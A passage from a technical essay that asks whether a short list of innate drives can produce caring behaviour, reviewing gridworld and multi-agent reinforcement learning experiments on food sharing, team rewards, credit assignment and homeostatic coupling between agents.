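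Alexander and Skyrms had varied only some of the assumptions. In both of their copying rules, players imitate success. Levy, in *Game Theory, Indirect Modeling and the Origins of Morality*, points out that people also pick up their morals from parents and prestigious members of the community, or go along with the majority. In a conformist population, whatever demand is common at the start would probably stay common, fair or not. Levy knew of nobody who had tested whether the fairness result holds under such rules, and he doubted that it would. He accepts that the models had improved, but says that modellers had come to understand an imagined world better and mistaken this for progress on the real one.

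The result also depends on the choice of game. Ernst (2005), in *Robustness and Conceptual Analysis in Evolutionary Game Theory*, notes that bargaining with neighbours greatly helps fairness in the cake game but makes little difference to cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, doubt that early humans often had to make simultaneous demands and lose everything if they asked for too much. O'Connor (2025) uses bargaining models from the same family to explain why unfairness is so common. If modellers can get either fairness or unfairness by changing the set-up, getting fairness is weak evidence about where fairness came from, at least until the kind of empirical work Barrett and colleagues asked for shows which set-up resembles human history.

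Another objection is that these models contain nothing that counts as morality. Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, traces it through a later article by D'Arms, who observed that the players don't need guilt. They stop demanding too much because it leaves them worse off. Alexander himself came to a similar view in 2007, arguing that people who punish a wrongdoer also want to see the wrongdoer suffer, and that such motives most need explaining. Volkov replies that a modeller can define morality in terms of emotions, define the emotions by what they do, and then put them into a simulation. Whether or not that works for morality, the objection also applies to any gridworld in which researchers count the meals agents pass to each other and treat the total as care.

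Gridworld researchers can follow Alexander and Skyrms in varying one assumption at a time and reporting what happens. They should also heed Levy's warning that a result can survive many variations because all of them share the same convenient assumption. If agents can directly read each other's hunger in every world a study uses, even a hundred worlds won't show how agents would behave if they had to infer it.

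### What failure would count

When agents fail to become caring, a defender of the hypothesis can reply that the network was too small, the world was too bare, the agents needed a longer childhood, or the designers left out an important drive. Any of these might be true. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued over a century ago that an experiment tests a group of assumptions together, so a failure doesn't show which of them is wrong.

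Suppose a small gridworld would produce care one time in five if the hypothesis is true, since so much else could go wrong, and one time in fifty if it is false. Starting from a probability of 0.5, a success would raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.91, while a failure would lower it only to 0.45. The experiment is worth running because a success would be strong evidence, but a defender of the hypothesis could reasonably give little weight to a failure.

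Researchers can make failure more informative by ruling out some other explanations for it beforehand. They could use the same network and the same world but reward some agents directly for sharing. If those agents learn to share, the world allows sharing and the network can learn the necessary steps. If agents with only the candidate drives still never share, a defender of the hypothesis has fewer ways to explain the failure. If this lowers the chance of failure under a true hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.3, failure would lower the hypothesis's probability from 0.5 to about 0.23. The defender could still argue that the agents never learned to detect their partner's hunger. Researchers could check this by trying to predict the partner's hunger from the network's internal activity.

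Even a clean failure of this sort counts against only one list of drives. The hypothesis is that *some* short list works, and a researcher could choose five drives from sixty candidates in 5,461,512 ways. No feasible series of failures would contradict the general claim, although repeated failures with capable learners in rich worlds should make people doubt it.

Defenders of the hypothesis therefore need to commit in advance to some limit on the drives they can invoke, because it is otherwise hard to see what result would count against it. One way is to name the drives. Byrnes, for example, proposes two friendly social rewards, for sympathy and approval. If a learner given both could clearly recognise other agents' feelings but still turned out indifferent to them, that would be real evidence against his account. Another way is to set a maximum number of drives. A defender who answers each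 failure by adding a drive will eventually have a list that is no longer compact, and a limit agreed at the start makes it possible to count those additions against the hypothesis.

### Sixty candidate instincts

The aintelope project set out to try this in 2022. Its three founders, from the effective altruism community in Hamburg, were answering a call from Byrnes for someone to reverse-engineer human social instincts. Within a few months they had built a toy world with a simple learning agent and collected more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and other sources. They wanted to show first that a fairly simple set of instincts can shape complex behaviour in one agent, and then that a few instincts can shape prosocial behaviour in a group. Ideally, the agents would behave as if they had values like altruism or honesty.

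By early 2024 the project had a simulated savanna, an agent that could have several instincts at once, and a policy on dangerous information. Volunteers had done all the work until September 2023, when the Foresight Institute began to fund two members. The team had run experiments on faster learning and on alignment, but in its update it gave no results and did not say whether instincts had made agents help each other.

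The team aimed to show that a few instincts *can* shape prosocial behaviour, which is a weak test of the compact value generator hypothesis. A team that can choose among sixty instincts, adjust the world and keep trying will probably get some agents to share food, whether or not human values come from a short list. Success would prove the behaviour claim but provide little evidence about the other three. The team's aim of finding out *whether* instincts shorten training was better designed, because comparing agents that have them with agents that don't could give either answer. Even so, faster learning would not show that an agent cares about others.

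Roland Pihlakas, who joined aintelope in 2023, published a set of gridworld safety benchmarks in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2025). Pihlakas doesn't present them as a test of where human values come from. Most of them involve a single agent that has to eat and drink the right amount, avoid danger or leave enough food to grow back. In Food Sharing, two agents live on a five-by-five grid with one food tile, and only one of them can eat at a time. An agent gains points for eating and loses them for going hungry and for moving. It also gains cooperation points whenever it lets the other agent eat.

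Pihlakas trained agents with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, for about a million steps each, and repeated this 100 times. Pihlakas compared them with an agent that acted at random and another that followed handwritten rules. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, played one practice episode, in which it could see its rewards, and then one test episode. The table gives average scores on Food Sharing, with the best version of each learning algorithm. In the first column the layout of the world kept changing, and in the second the agents were tested on the layout they had trained on.

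| Agent | Changing layout | Fixed layout |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −87.45 | −87.55 |
| DQN | −81.79 | −5.50 |
| PPO | −88.87 | −3.64 |
| A2C | −88.99 | −93.31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.35 | no result |
| Handwritten rules | 41.50 | 48.50 |

When the layout changed, none of the trained agents did much better than acting at random. DQN and PPO improved greatly on a fixed layout, which suggests that they had learned that particular map. Care has to guide action in unfamiliar situations, and these agents couldn't cope with a rearranged room. The scores also combine eating, hunger, movement and cooperation, so we can't tell from a total of −3.64 how often any agent gave way at the food. Averages can also hide rare failures. In some of the experiments, Pihlakas saw DQN do notably well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%.

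The poor scores shouldn't count against the compact value generator hypothesis, because an agent that can't regulate its own eating can't show what its drives might have led it to do for others. In a simpler benchmark, a single agent only had to eat neither too little nor too much. With changing layouts, the best trained agent scored −90.68, almost the same as the random agent's −90.75, while the handwritten rules scored 8.20. DQN could find food, since it collected it almost perfectly when more was always better, but it couldn't learn when to stop eating.

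Good scores would also have been hard to interpret, because the benchmark rewards agents directly for sharing. GPT-4o-mini's positive score comes from a single 400-step test episode, and the model had already been trained on a great deal of text about sharing. The same model scored −92.75 on the benchmark about eating the right amount, slightly worse than acting at random.

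## What a team reward already guarantees

Pihlakas's benchmark rewarded agents directly for letting each other eat. A more general way to get cooperation is to reward each agent for the other's success, whatever that consists of. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, simple algebra shows how large this reward has to be for the agents to cooperate.

In the version of the game used earlier, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets nothing. Let each player's reward be its own payoff plus *w* times the other's:

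$$u_{\text{own}} = r_{\text{own}} + w\,r_{\text{other}}$$

With *w* at 0, the players are selfish. With *w* at 1, both receive the sum of the two payoffs, which is the plain team reward. The row player's reward is then:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3 + 3*w* | 4*w* |
| **Row player defects** | 4 | 1 + *w* |

If the column player cooperates, the row player does better by cooperating when

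$$3 + 3w > 4 \;\Rightarrow\; 3w > 1 \;\Rightarrow\; w > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If the column player defects, the row player does better by cooperating when

$$4w > 1 + w \;\Rightarrow\; 3w > 1 \;\Rightarrow\; w > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The threshold is the same whether the column player cooperates or defects, because by cooperating the row player always gives up 1 point and the column player gains 3. With *w* at 0.5, cooperating earns 4.5 instead of 4 against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 1.5 against a defector. The game is symmetrical, so when *w* is above a third, both players should cooperate even if they never meet again and neither trusts the other.

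Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, find the same threshold with a different method. Their players keep a share *s* of their own payoff and hand over the rest, and in this game cooperation becomes the better move once they keep less than three-quarters. A player who keeps three-quarters of its own points and receives a quarter of the other's weights the other's points a third as much as its own. They also prove that if *n* players each keep 1/*n* of their payoff and divide the rest equally among the others, everyone gets an equal share of the total, so each player does best by cooperating in any game where cooperating always raises the total.

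Willis and colleagues describe this as a contract between self-interested parties, not as altruism. Villagers, for example, might agree to share the wood they cut so that nobody gains by stripping the forest. The equation is the same for two devoted friends and for two strangers with a profit-sharing agreement. So if an agent with *w* above a third learns to cooperate, the reward already explains why, and we don't need to suppose that the agent cares about its partner.

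### Dirty rivers and bare trees

Most of the evidence on team rewards comes from two gridworld games with many players. In Clean Up, agents earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty, and cleaning it earns nothing. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch never recovers once agents have eaten all its apples. Selfish agents leave the cleaning to others in the first game and eat too much in the second.

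In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 21 games with three learning algorithms. They also trained "prosocial" versions that shared all their rewards, except in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The table gives the average score per agent in four of the games. Where the three algorithms differ noticeably, it shows the lowest and highest averages.

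| Game | Selfish reward | Team reward | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 37 to 189 | 0.1 |
| Commons Harvest (open field) | 16 | 51 to 66 | 30 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma on a map | 7 | 19 to 23 | 0.9 |
| Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles | 82 to 238 | 5 to 74 | 0.3 |

In Commons Harvest, the selfish agents did worse than agents that moved at random, because they had become good enough at finding apples to destroy the supply. The team reward greatly improved results in all three social dilemmas but worsened them in the chemistry game, where agents carry molecules to keep reactions going. The prosocial agents scored below the selfish ones over the whole suite.

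The researchers then placed the trained agents among bots they had never met. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a prosocial agent that joined seven steady cooperators scored about 6, while a selfish agent scored between 21 and 31 by exploiting them. In Commons Harvest, the prosocial agents did at least as well as the selfish ones when two greedy bots joined the group, but worse when six did. In Clean Up, the prosocial agents mostly kept their lead.

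These tests counted only the points of the agents under test, so a low score doesn't mean that an agent had stopped helping. With *w* at 1, cooperating is the better move even against a defector, by 4 points to 2 in the matrix above, so an agent that lets others exploit it is doing what its reward favours. The bots earned more on average alongside prosocial agents. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that the agents had trained only with other cooperators and had never learned to do anything else, which is simpler than supposing that they were kind to strangers.

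In *SocialJax*, a faster suite of similar games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) varied *w* in steps. In the two-player game Coins, taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose points. In Gift Refinement, tokens become more valuable when an agent gives them away. The table shows mean returns for five of the nine games.

| Game | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.25 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.75 | *w* = 1 |
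|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest (open field) | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma on a map | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

The full team reward beat the selfish reward in all nine games. But the best amount of sharing varied a good deal, and in Clean Up a half-shared reward did nearly twice as well as a fully shared one.

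In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for the threshold in games like these, where it can't be calculated by hand. They first trained seven agents, each for its own reward, then increased reward sharing in stages to see when the agents would stop acting selfishly. In Commons Harvest, the group's average total rose from 295 points when *w* was a third to 540 when it was 0.4. In Clean Up, the total was highest when *w* was 0.5.

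A designer can be wrong about whether a game is a social dilemma. A third game, Externality Mushrooms, seemed to offer the same temptation to be selfish, but sharing rewards slightly lowered the total. The researchers tested different mixtures of players and found that the group did best with one defector. Cooperating therefore did not always raise the total, so the general result did not apply.

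Greater ability doesn't seem to make up for scoring each agent only on its own results. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models, including Claude Opus 5.5, play versions of both games with hidden rules. Each agent saw only its own score and could keep notes between rounds. Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games, but in the harvest game every team eventually used up the apples.

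### Why agents fail to learn from a good reward

The algebra shows which move earns more, but an agent has to discover this by trial and error, which a team reward can make hard. Suppose you clean a patch of river, and over the next minute six other agents eat some apples and miss others. Your reward rises and falls with the apples they eat, and hardly any of that variation is due to you. Working out which actions earned a reward is called credit assignment.

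A rough calculation shows how sharing adds to the difficulty. If the payoffs of *n* agents vary independently and by the same amount, the fraction of the variance in an agent's reward that comes from its own payoff is

$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,w^2}$$

For seven agents, this is 100% with a selfish reward, 40% with *w* at 0.5 and 14% with a full team reward. Real payoffs are not independent, but the formula suggests why half-sharing can work so well. The agent still has an incentive to clean the river, and it can also learn that eating apples is rewarding.

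Agents trained on a full team reward can still fail to maximise it. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) trained seven agents on Clean Up to maximise the sum of everyone's returns. Only two learned to harvest apples, while the other five cleaned the river or did nothing, and the group ate about 40 apples per episode. The researchers then replaced the sum with the sum of the logarithms of the agents' expected returns, which makes a gain count for more when it goes to an agent that has little. All seven learned to harvest, and the total rose to about 120. The second objective is still built entirely from the agents' payoffs, so it is an improved team reward.

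Some learners also become "lazy agents", which share in the reward but contribute little. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes one way this happens. When one agent has learned something useful, a second agent that is still experimenting tends to get in its way. This lowers the shared reward, so the second agent learns to keep still. According to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023), agents also have trouble distinguishing a teammate's experiments from random events in the world. In Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues found that seven agents with a full team reward coordinated so poorly that all would have been better off if six had stood in an empty corner while the seventh harvested as it had learned to do alone.

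*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) surveys several remedies. One is to give each agent a "difference reward", which is its marginal contribution to the team's total. Others split the team's expected reward into a part for each agent, or compare an action with what the agent might have done instead. But lazy agents remain a problem, including in teams of language models, according to *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025).

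For anyone looking for care in these experiments, a group's score is therefore a poor guide to what its members are doing. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) point out in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* that a team can solve its task while some members contribute nothing. An agent that does contribute can also seem more selfless than it is. In one of the Clean Up groups that Willis and colleagues trained with shared rewards, an agent cleaned the river full time and never ate an apple, but it received a share of the reward for every apple the others ate.

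### One line of code

Defenders of the compact value generator hypothesis can reply that easy success is what they predicted, since "add *w* times the other agent's payoff" is about as short as a specification of drives can be. In SocialJax, this rule raised the return in Clean Up from 0 to well over 1,000, and the simplicity of the reward is no reason to dismiss that result. Byrnes's proposed rule for human sympathy, in its simplified form, is hardly longer.

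As far as the behaviour claim goes, this is a good reply, and the experiments above leave little doubt that the claim is true.

But the line of code is short only because the simulator already specifies who the agents are and how well each is doing. In Clean Up, the designer defined an agent's welfare as the number of apples it eats. The program stores that number in a variable, keeps a list of which things in the world are agents, and treats an apple as worth the same to all of them. A brain has no such variable to read, which is the grounding problem again, and neither does an engineer who wants an AI to care about people. A fair count of the recipe's length would have to include whatever identifies people and measures their welfare in the real world. If that required a long description of human welfare, the recipe would no longer be compact.

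Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, also complain that earlier work relies on other agents' true rewards, a signal that "exists in simulation but rarely outside it". They try to replace it with an estimate. Each of their agents learns from its own experience to predict the reward that follows from what it sees and does. It then applies the same model to what another agent sees and does, to estimate the reward it would have received in that agent's place.

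In a game called Escape Room, three of five agents must each give up a point to pull a lever so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. Selfish agents never pull it. Agents that wanted the others to do well, and relied on their own estimates of the others' rewards, reached the maximum group score of 17. In Clean Up, agents with estimates produced about as much as agents that could see the true rewards. In Commons Harvest, the best agents with estimates doubled the selfish agents' total but fell short of those that saw the true rewards, probably because their estimates were worst in that game.

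This is the best evidence here for the compact hypothesis, because a learner supplied something that the designer would otherwise have had to provide. The designers still provided a lot. During training, every agent received the others' observations and actions, with each observation already laid out from the other agent's point of view. In the main experiments all the agents also had the same reward function, so what pleased one would please another. When Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents in Clean Up, an agent's estimate no longer measured what the apple was worth to its neighbour. It measured what the apple would have been worth to the agent itself, rather as a man who loves opera might buy opera tickets for all his friends. (The two agents got no extra apples, but neither did they when the others could see their true rewards.)

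The agents' objective still gave weight to the others' estimated payoffs, so they had a direct incentive to cooperate. The experiment provides evidence about how an agent could detect another's welfare, but not about whether the agent came to value that welfare for its own sake.

A proposed drive therefore has to do more than make agents share. If it depends on how well another agent is doing, the agent with the drive should have to infer that from what it could plausibly perceive. The drive should also be compared with a fair baseline. A new drive that scored 1,500 in SocialJax's Clean Up would easily beat both the selfish reward and the full team reward, but it would lose to a reward with *w* at 0.5. Without that comparison, researchers might conclude that the drive had created a social motive when it had only made credit assignment easier.

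The researchers should also estimate the drive's equivalent *w* by measuring how much an agent's reward rises when its partner gains a point. Suppose *w* is 0.1 in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating with a cooperator then earns 3.3 and defecting earns 4, so an agent that simply learns to maximize its reward will defect. If it still cooperates after long training in which it has often tried defecting, the reward for its partner's success can't explain why, and the cooperation is worth investigating.

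## Agents that feel another's hunger as their own

Yoshida and Man gave their agents bodies that run down and need food, and looked for what would lead a well-fed agent to feed a hungry one. They found that homeostatic coupling did this, by making another agent's bodily deficit count as part of one's own in the reward. Of the experiments with small agents, theirs comes closest in spirit to the compact value generator hypothesis, because the reward imitates hunger, a real innate drive, and adds a rough equivalent of sympathy.

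The hunger part comes from earlier work. Biologists had models of how a body corrects a deficit, but these didn't explain how an animal learns the long series of steps that leads to a meal. Reinforcement learning explained how the steps are learned but took the rewards as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined the two by defining reward as a fall in drive, the distance between the body's present state and its ideal state. The five-cell food world uses a version of this reward, equal to 100 times the fall in the square of the energy level.

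They also proved that under this definition, seeking reward and keeping the body in balance are the same task, provided that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number slightly below 1, the total reward is

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,(D_t-D_{t+1}) \;=\; D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

The starting drive, D₀, is fixed, so the agent can raise its total only by keeping its drive low from then on. If γ were exactly 1, gains and losses would cancel, and the total would depend only on the body's starting and final states. An agent could then starve for a month without lowering its total, as long as it ate well at the end.

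The same short rule can produce precautions that look like foresight, at least where the agent's own body is concerned. Ethanol lowers an animal's body temperature, but when experimenters gave a distinctive cue before each injection, the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same precaution from drive reduction alone.

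### Eating and passing, worked by hand

Yoshida and Man based their simplest world on experiments by the primatologist Frans de Waal, in which a mesh separated two capuchin monkeys and only one had food. As in the five-cell world, one agent, the Possessor, has access to food and the other, the Partner, does not. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. A High agent has a 0.1 chance of becoming Low at each step, and a Low agent stays Low until it eats. The Possessor can EAT, which makes its own energy High, or PASS, which makes the Partner's energy High. The Partner takes no actions. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

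The drive is the negative logarithm of a state's probability in a healthy body. Yoshida and Man set this probability at 0.95 for the High state and 0.05 for the Low state, which gives drives of 0.051 and 2.996. They trained the Possessor under four conditions.

| Condition | Possessor sees the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts in the reward | Passes food |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely |
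| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Affective | No | Yes | Often, including when the Partner is not hungry |
| Full | Yes | Yes | More selectively, when the Partner is hungry |

In the affective and full conditions, the Possessor's drive is

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}, \qquad w = 0.5$$

Since the reward is the fall in D, the Possessor receives its own reward plus half the reward the Partner would have earned. This is the team reward from the previous section with *w* set to 0.5.

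Suppose the Possessor is fed and the Partner is hungry. The present drive is the same whatever the Possessor does, so the better action is the one that leads to the lower expected drive at the next step. If it passes food, the Partner becomes High, but the Possessor runs a 0.1 chance of becoming Low:

$$0.9(0.051) + 0.1(2.996) + 0.5(0.051) \approx 0.37$$

If it eats, its own energy is sure to be High, but the Partner stays hungry:

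$$0.051 + 0.5(2.996) \approx 1.55$$

Passing is clearly better. Without coupling, the Partner's terms disappear, leaving 0.35 for passing and 0.05 for eating, and the Possessor should eat. Seeing the Partner's hunger changes neither number, so a Possessor that only observes its Partner has no reason to behave differently from one that can't see it.

The same calculation for every combination of states, with coupling, gives the following expected drives.

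| Possessor | Partner | If it eats | If it passes | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.22 | 0.37 | Eat |
| High | Low | 1.55 | 0.37 | Pass |
| Low | High | 0.22 | 3.02 | Eat |
| Low | Low | 1.55 | 3.02 | Eat |

A coupled Possessor that can see its Partner should feed itself first and then feed the Partner when the Partner needs it. Passing food adds a 0.1 chance that the Possessor goes hungry and certainly relieves the Partner's hunger, so any *w* above 0.1 is enough to make passing worthwhile, and Yoshida and Man set *w* to 0.5.

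The arithmetic also explains why the Possessor in the affective condition gave away so much food. It can't see the Partner, so it has to act on the chance that the Partner is hungry. With *w* at 0.5, a fed Possessor should pass food once that chance exceeds one in nine (about 11%), and it is already 19% after the Partner has gone two steps without a meal. The Possessor should therefore pass food every few steps, often when the Partner isn't hungry.

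The trained agents looked more than one step ahead, but this doesn't help the Partner if its hunger doesn't affect the Possessor's reward. Yoshida and Man concluded from a diagram of every possible transition that eating is always best for a Possessor whose reward depends only on its own body. The main finding, that sharing appears only with coupling, follows from the reward function if the learning algorithm works, so it barely changes how likely the compact value generator hypothesis is.

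The episode ended for both agents if the Partner starved, but this gave a fed Possessor no selfish reason to share. The Possessor earned reward only by reducing its drive. Once it was fed and kept eating, its drive stayed at 0.051 and its reward was 0 at every step, so it lost nothing when the episode ended. If Yoshida and Man had instead given it a point for every step survived, it would have had a selfish reason to share, and the agents without coupling might have looked just as generous as those with it.

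### Carrying food further

The five-cell world makes helping harder, because the Possessor has to carry the food the length of the row. Under coupling, the Possessor now also has to choose which of two partly hungry bodies should get a meal. Because the drive is squared, a meal is worth more to the hungrier body. If we ignore the walk, a Possessor at an energy level of −0.3 gains more by giving its food away than by eating it once the Partner's level is below about −0.55. As in the simpler world, Possessors learned to help only when Yoshida and Man coupled the two drives.

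Their third world is an open field where both agents can move, collect food, eat it and hand it over at close range. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move and depends on the other to bring it food. Accidents can also drop an agent to that level. In one sequence from a coupled pair, a mobile agent collects food and takes it to the stranded one, which then starts moving again. Agents without coupling didn't learn to do this. The pattern was the same in Yoshida and Man's 2024 version, where a meal was worth 0.3 units of energy, and in the 2025 version, where it was worth 0.1.

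In the field, a selfish agent has something to gain from a living partner, because it may be the next to get stuck. But while both agents could move, each had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps. Training also discounted rewards by 1% per step, so a rescue 500 steps away was worth less than a hundredth of a rescue now. The selfish agents' failure is therefore weak evidence about self-interest in general. With more frequent accidents or less discounting, they might have learned to look after each other without any coupling.

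Real capuchins seem to use more than coupling. de Waal and Berger (2000) describe how the monkey with food comes up to the mesh and drops crumbs or whole pieces while its partner reaches through for them. The monkeys shared more after working together successfully than after one had worked alone, and they gave away less of their best food. Sharing within a pair also went both ways over time, and de Waal (2000) suggests that memory and each monkey's attitude to the other play a part. Yoshida and Man's Partner can't return a favour in the food-sharing world, so the model copies the cage setup of these experiments but leaves out much of the behaviour that needs explaining.

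### Where the term sits in the program

To find out what coupling does, Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the comparison with a hand-written controller that does not learn. The controller simulates how each possible series of actions would change its own internal state and picks the series with the best result.

In a one-step version, a Possessor with an energy level of 0.55 faces a Partner with 0.20. The Possessor switches from eating the food to passing it when the coupling weight λ exceeds about 0.91. Compared with no coupling, a weight of 0.95 lowers the Possessor's final energy from 0.79 to 0.54 and raises the Partner's from 0.19 to 0.44. In a second task, the Possessor carried food along a corridor and handed it over at the ninth step. When Sanyal disconnected the coupling or fed it a false reading of the Partner's energy, the Possessor stopped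 helping in both tasks. A sham operation that left the coupling intact made no difference.

In an easy version of the corridor, a weight of 0.25 was enough for the Possessor to help. When Sanyal made living and moving use more energy, no weight up to 1 led the Possessor to rescue its Partner in the time available. An agent in a gridworld can therefore fail to help because of its energy budget, even when its social drive is strong.

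Sanyal argues that this is more than a relabelled social reward, because the controller scores only its own predicted state. But one of the quantities it scores is "body-budget error", which Sanyal defines as the Possessor's own distress plus λ times the Partner's. Substituting that definition into the score gives

$$-0.4\,(d_{\text{self}} + \lambda\, d_{\text{other}})$$

and the second half is a penalty for the Partner's distress. Whether that penalty enters as a feeling or as a goal may matter a great deal to a biologist. It makes no difference to the prediction that a large enough penalty will lead the agent to help. Sanyal accepts that the failure of mere observation is a fact about this controller, in which coupling is the only path from the Partner's state to the score, and makes no claim that the agent has empathy or consciousness.

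Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) draw a larger conclusion in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They argue that care can grow out of having a body that can be damaged and die, "not as an externally imposed value", and cite Yoshida and Man's result as their most direct support. But those agents had vulnerable bodies in all four conditions and shared food only after the researchers had written the Partner's deficit into the reward, which suggests, if anything, that vulnerability is not enough to produce care.

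Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect agents that plan far ahead to protect others, because living, capable companions keep more future options open. The experiment leaves this open. The Partner in the food-sharing and five-cell worlds was useless to the Possessor, and the agents in the field discounted the future too heavily for distant favours to affect their choices. A test would need patient agents that depend on one another.

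### Reading hunger from a face

Up to this point, the simulator gave the Possessor the Partner's exact energy level, which avoids the grounding problem. In the 2025 version, Yoshida and Man withheld this information in the food-sharing and five-cell worlds, so the Possessor had to infer it.

Each agent now has a visible "expression", which is a list of five numbers. A fixed function, chosen at random at the start, turns an agent's energy level into its expression, and the function is the same for both agents. The designers don't tell the Possessor what the function is. But it has access to both its own energy and its own expression, so it can learn to run the function backwards. It trains a small network, the self-decoder, to recover the first from the second by reducing the average squared error:

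$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(\mathrm{dec}_\theta(v_n)-s_n\bigr)^2$$

Here *vₙ* and *sₙ* are the Possessor's own expression and energy at a given moment, and θ is the network's weights. The Possessor then gives the decoder the Partner's expression and treats the output as the Partner's energy. In the coupled conditions, the square of this estimate replaces the Partner's true drive in the reward. This is roughly how you might recognise that a colleague is exhausted, by knowing how your own face looks when you are tired.

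Yoshida and Man compared trained decoders with decoders that kept their random starting weights. They also varied whether the Possessor's policy received the Partner's raw expression or the decoded estimate. The table shows how many steps both agents stayed alive in the five-cell world, averaged over 20 runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
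| Observation only, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Observation only, decoded | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Both, raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Both, decoded | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts in perfect balance and never eats reaches the fatal level of −1 after about 333 steps. Possessors that could only observe therefore did about as well as if they had ignored the Partner. With coupling and a trained decoder, the pair lasted six to eight times as long. Whether the policy received raw or decoded expressions made little difference, so the decoder mattered mainly because it supplied the reward.

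Surprisingly, pairs that used untrained decoders in the reward survived several times longer than neglected ones, even though the output of these decoders bears no intended relation to hunger. Yoshida and Man saw nothing similar in the food-sharing world. They suspect that the continuous energy levels in the five-cell world are responsible, and call for more experiments.

Chance may explain much of it. Even a random decoder's output changes when the Partner eats, because the Partner's expression changes. The square of that output will happen to fall in some runs, rewarding the Possessor for feeding the Partner, and rise in others, punishing it. The resulting mixture of long and short survivals would fit the very wide confidence intervals. If so, some Possessors kept their Partners alive by responding to a number that didn't measure hunger.

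With coupling alone, the intervals for trained and untrained decoders overlap a lot, so the benefit of reading expressions correctly is uncertain. But when the Possessor could also observe the Partner, trained decoders more than doubled survival, and the intervals don't overlap.

### How much of the grounding problem this solves

The self-decoder is a small working version of one step in Byrnes's account of sympathy, in which a predictor learns from your own feelings and then infers somebody else's. Byrnes infers in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel. If you imagine Zoe looking at a saxophone, your brainstem can't use that information, because it has no concept of a saxophone. Yoshida and Man's reward rule can't use an expression directly either, but it can use the energy level that the decoder provides.

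This is real progress for the compact hypothesis, because nobody had to specify what hunger looks like. The expression code was random, and the method would presumably have worked with many others. The instruction "learn to read your own expression, then apply what you have learned to others" is also very short. Mohamed and colleagues' agents each estimated another agent's rewards from that agent's observations and actions. Animals rarely have that kind of access to one another, so an outward expression is a more natural starting point.

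The designers still solved most of the hard part themselves, by giving both agents the same kind of body, the same single need and exactly the same way of turning that need into an expression. If the Partner had used a different random function, the trained decoder would have produced numbers with no dependable connection to the Partner's hunger, and survival would probably have fallen towards the untrained figures. Assuming shared expressions is reasonable for monkeys, since members of one species do share many of them, but it is much less reasonable for an AI that has to care about people, because the AI has no hunger or tears of its own to learn from.

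The Possessor also received its own expression and the Partner's in the same format, as five numbers each. A baby feels its own face from the inside but sees its mother's from the outside, and has to connect the two. The Possessor did not have to discover that another agent existed either, because one set of inputs always carried only the Partner's expression. A brain receives no such labelled input, which is largely why Byrnes's account needs innate detectors for other people.

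The Partner also had no way to look hungrier than it was. Byrnes notes in *Social drives 1* that if you care about someone's feelings, that person can manipulate you by displaying the right ones. If a Possessor had several partners and some exaggerated their hunger, it would have to learn whose expressions to trust.

### Why the estimate has to enter the reward

Some researchers think none of this machinery is necessary. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Millidge argues that a brain has to predict rewards in situations it has never met, and does so by treating similar situations alike. Your being hugged is similar to my being hugged, so I may come to find both pleasant, even if my innate drives are entirely selfish. On this view, a capable learner develops basic empathy without a separate drive for it, which would shorten the list of drives further.

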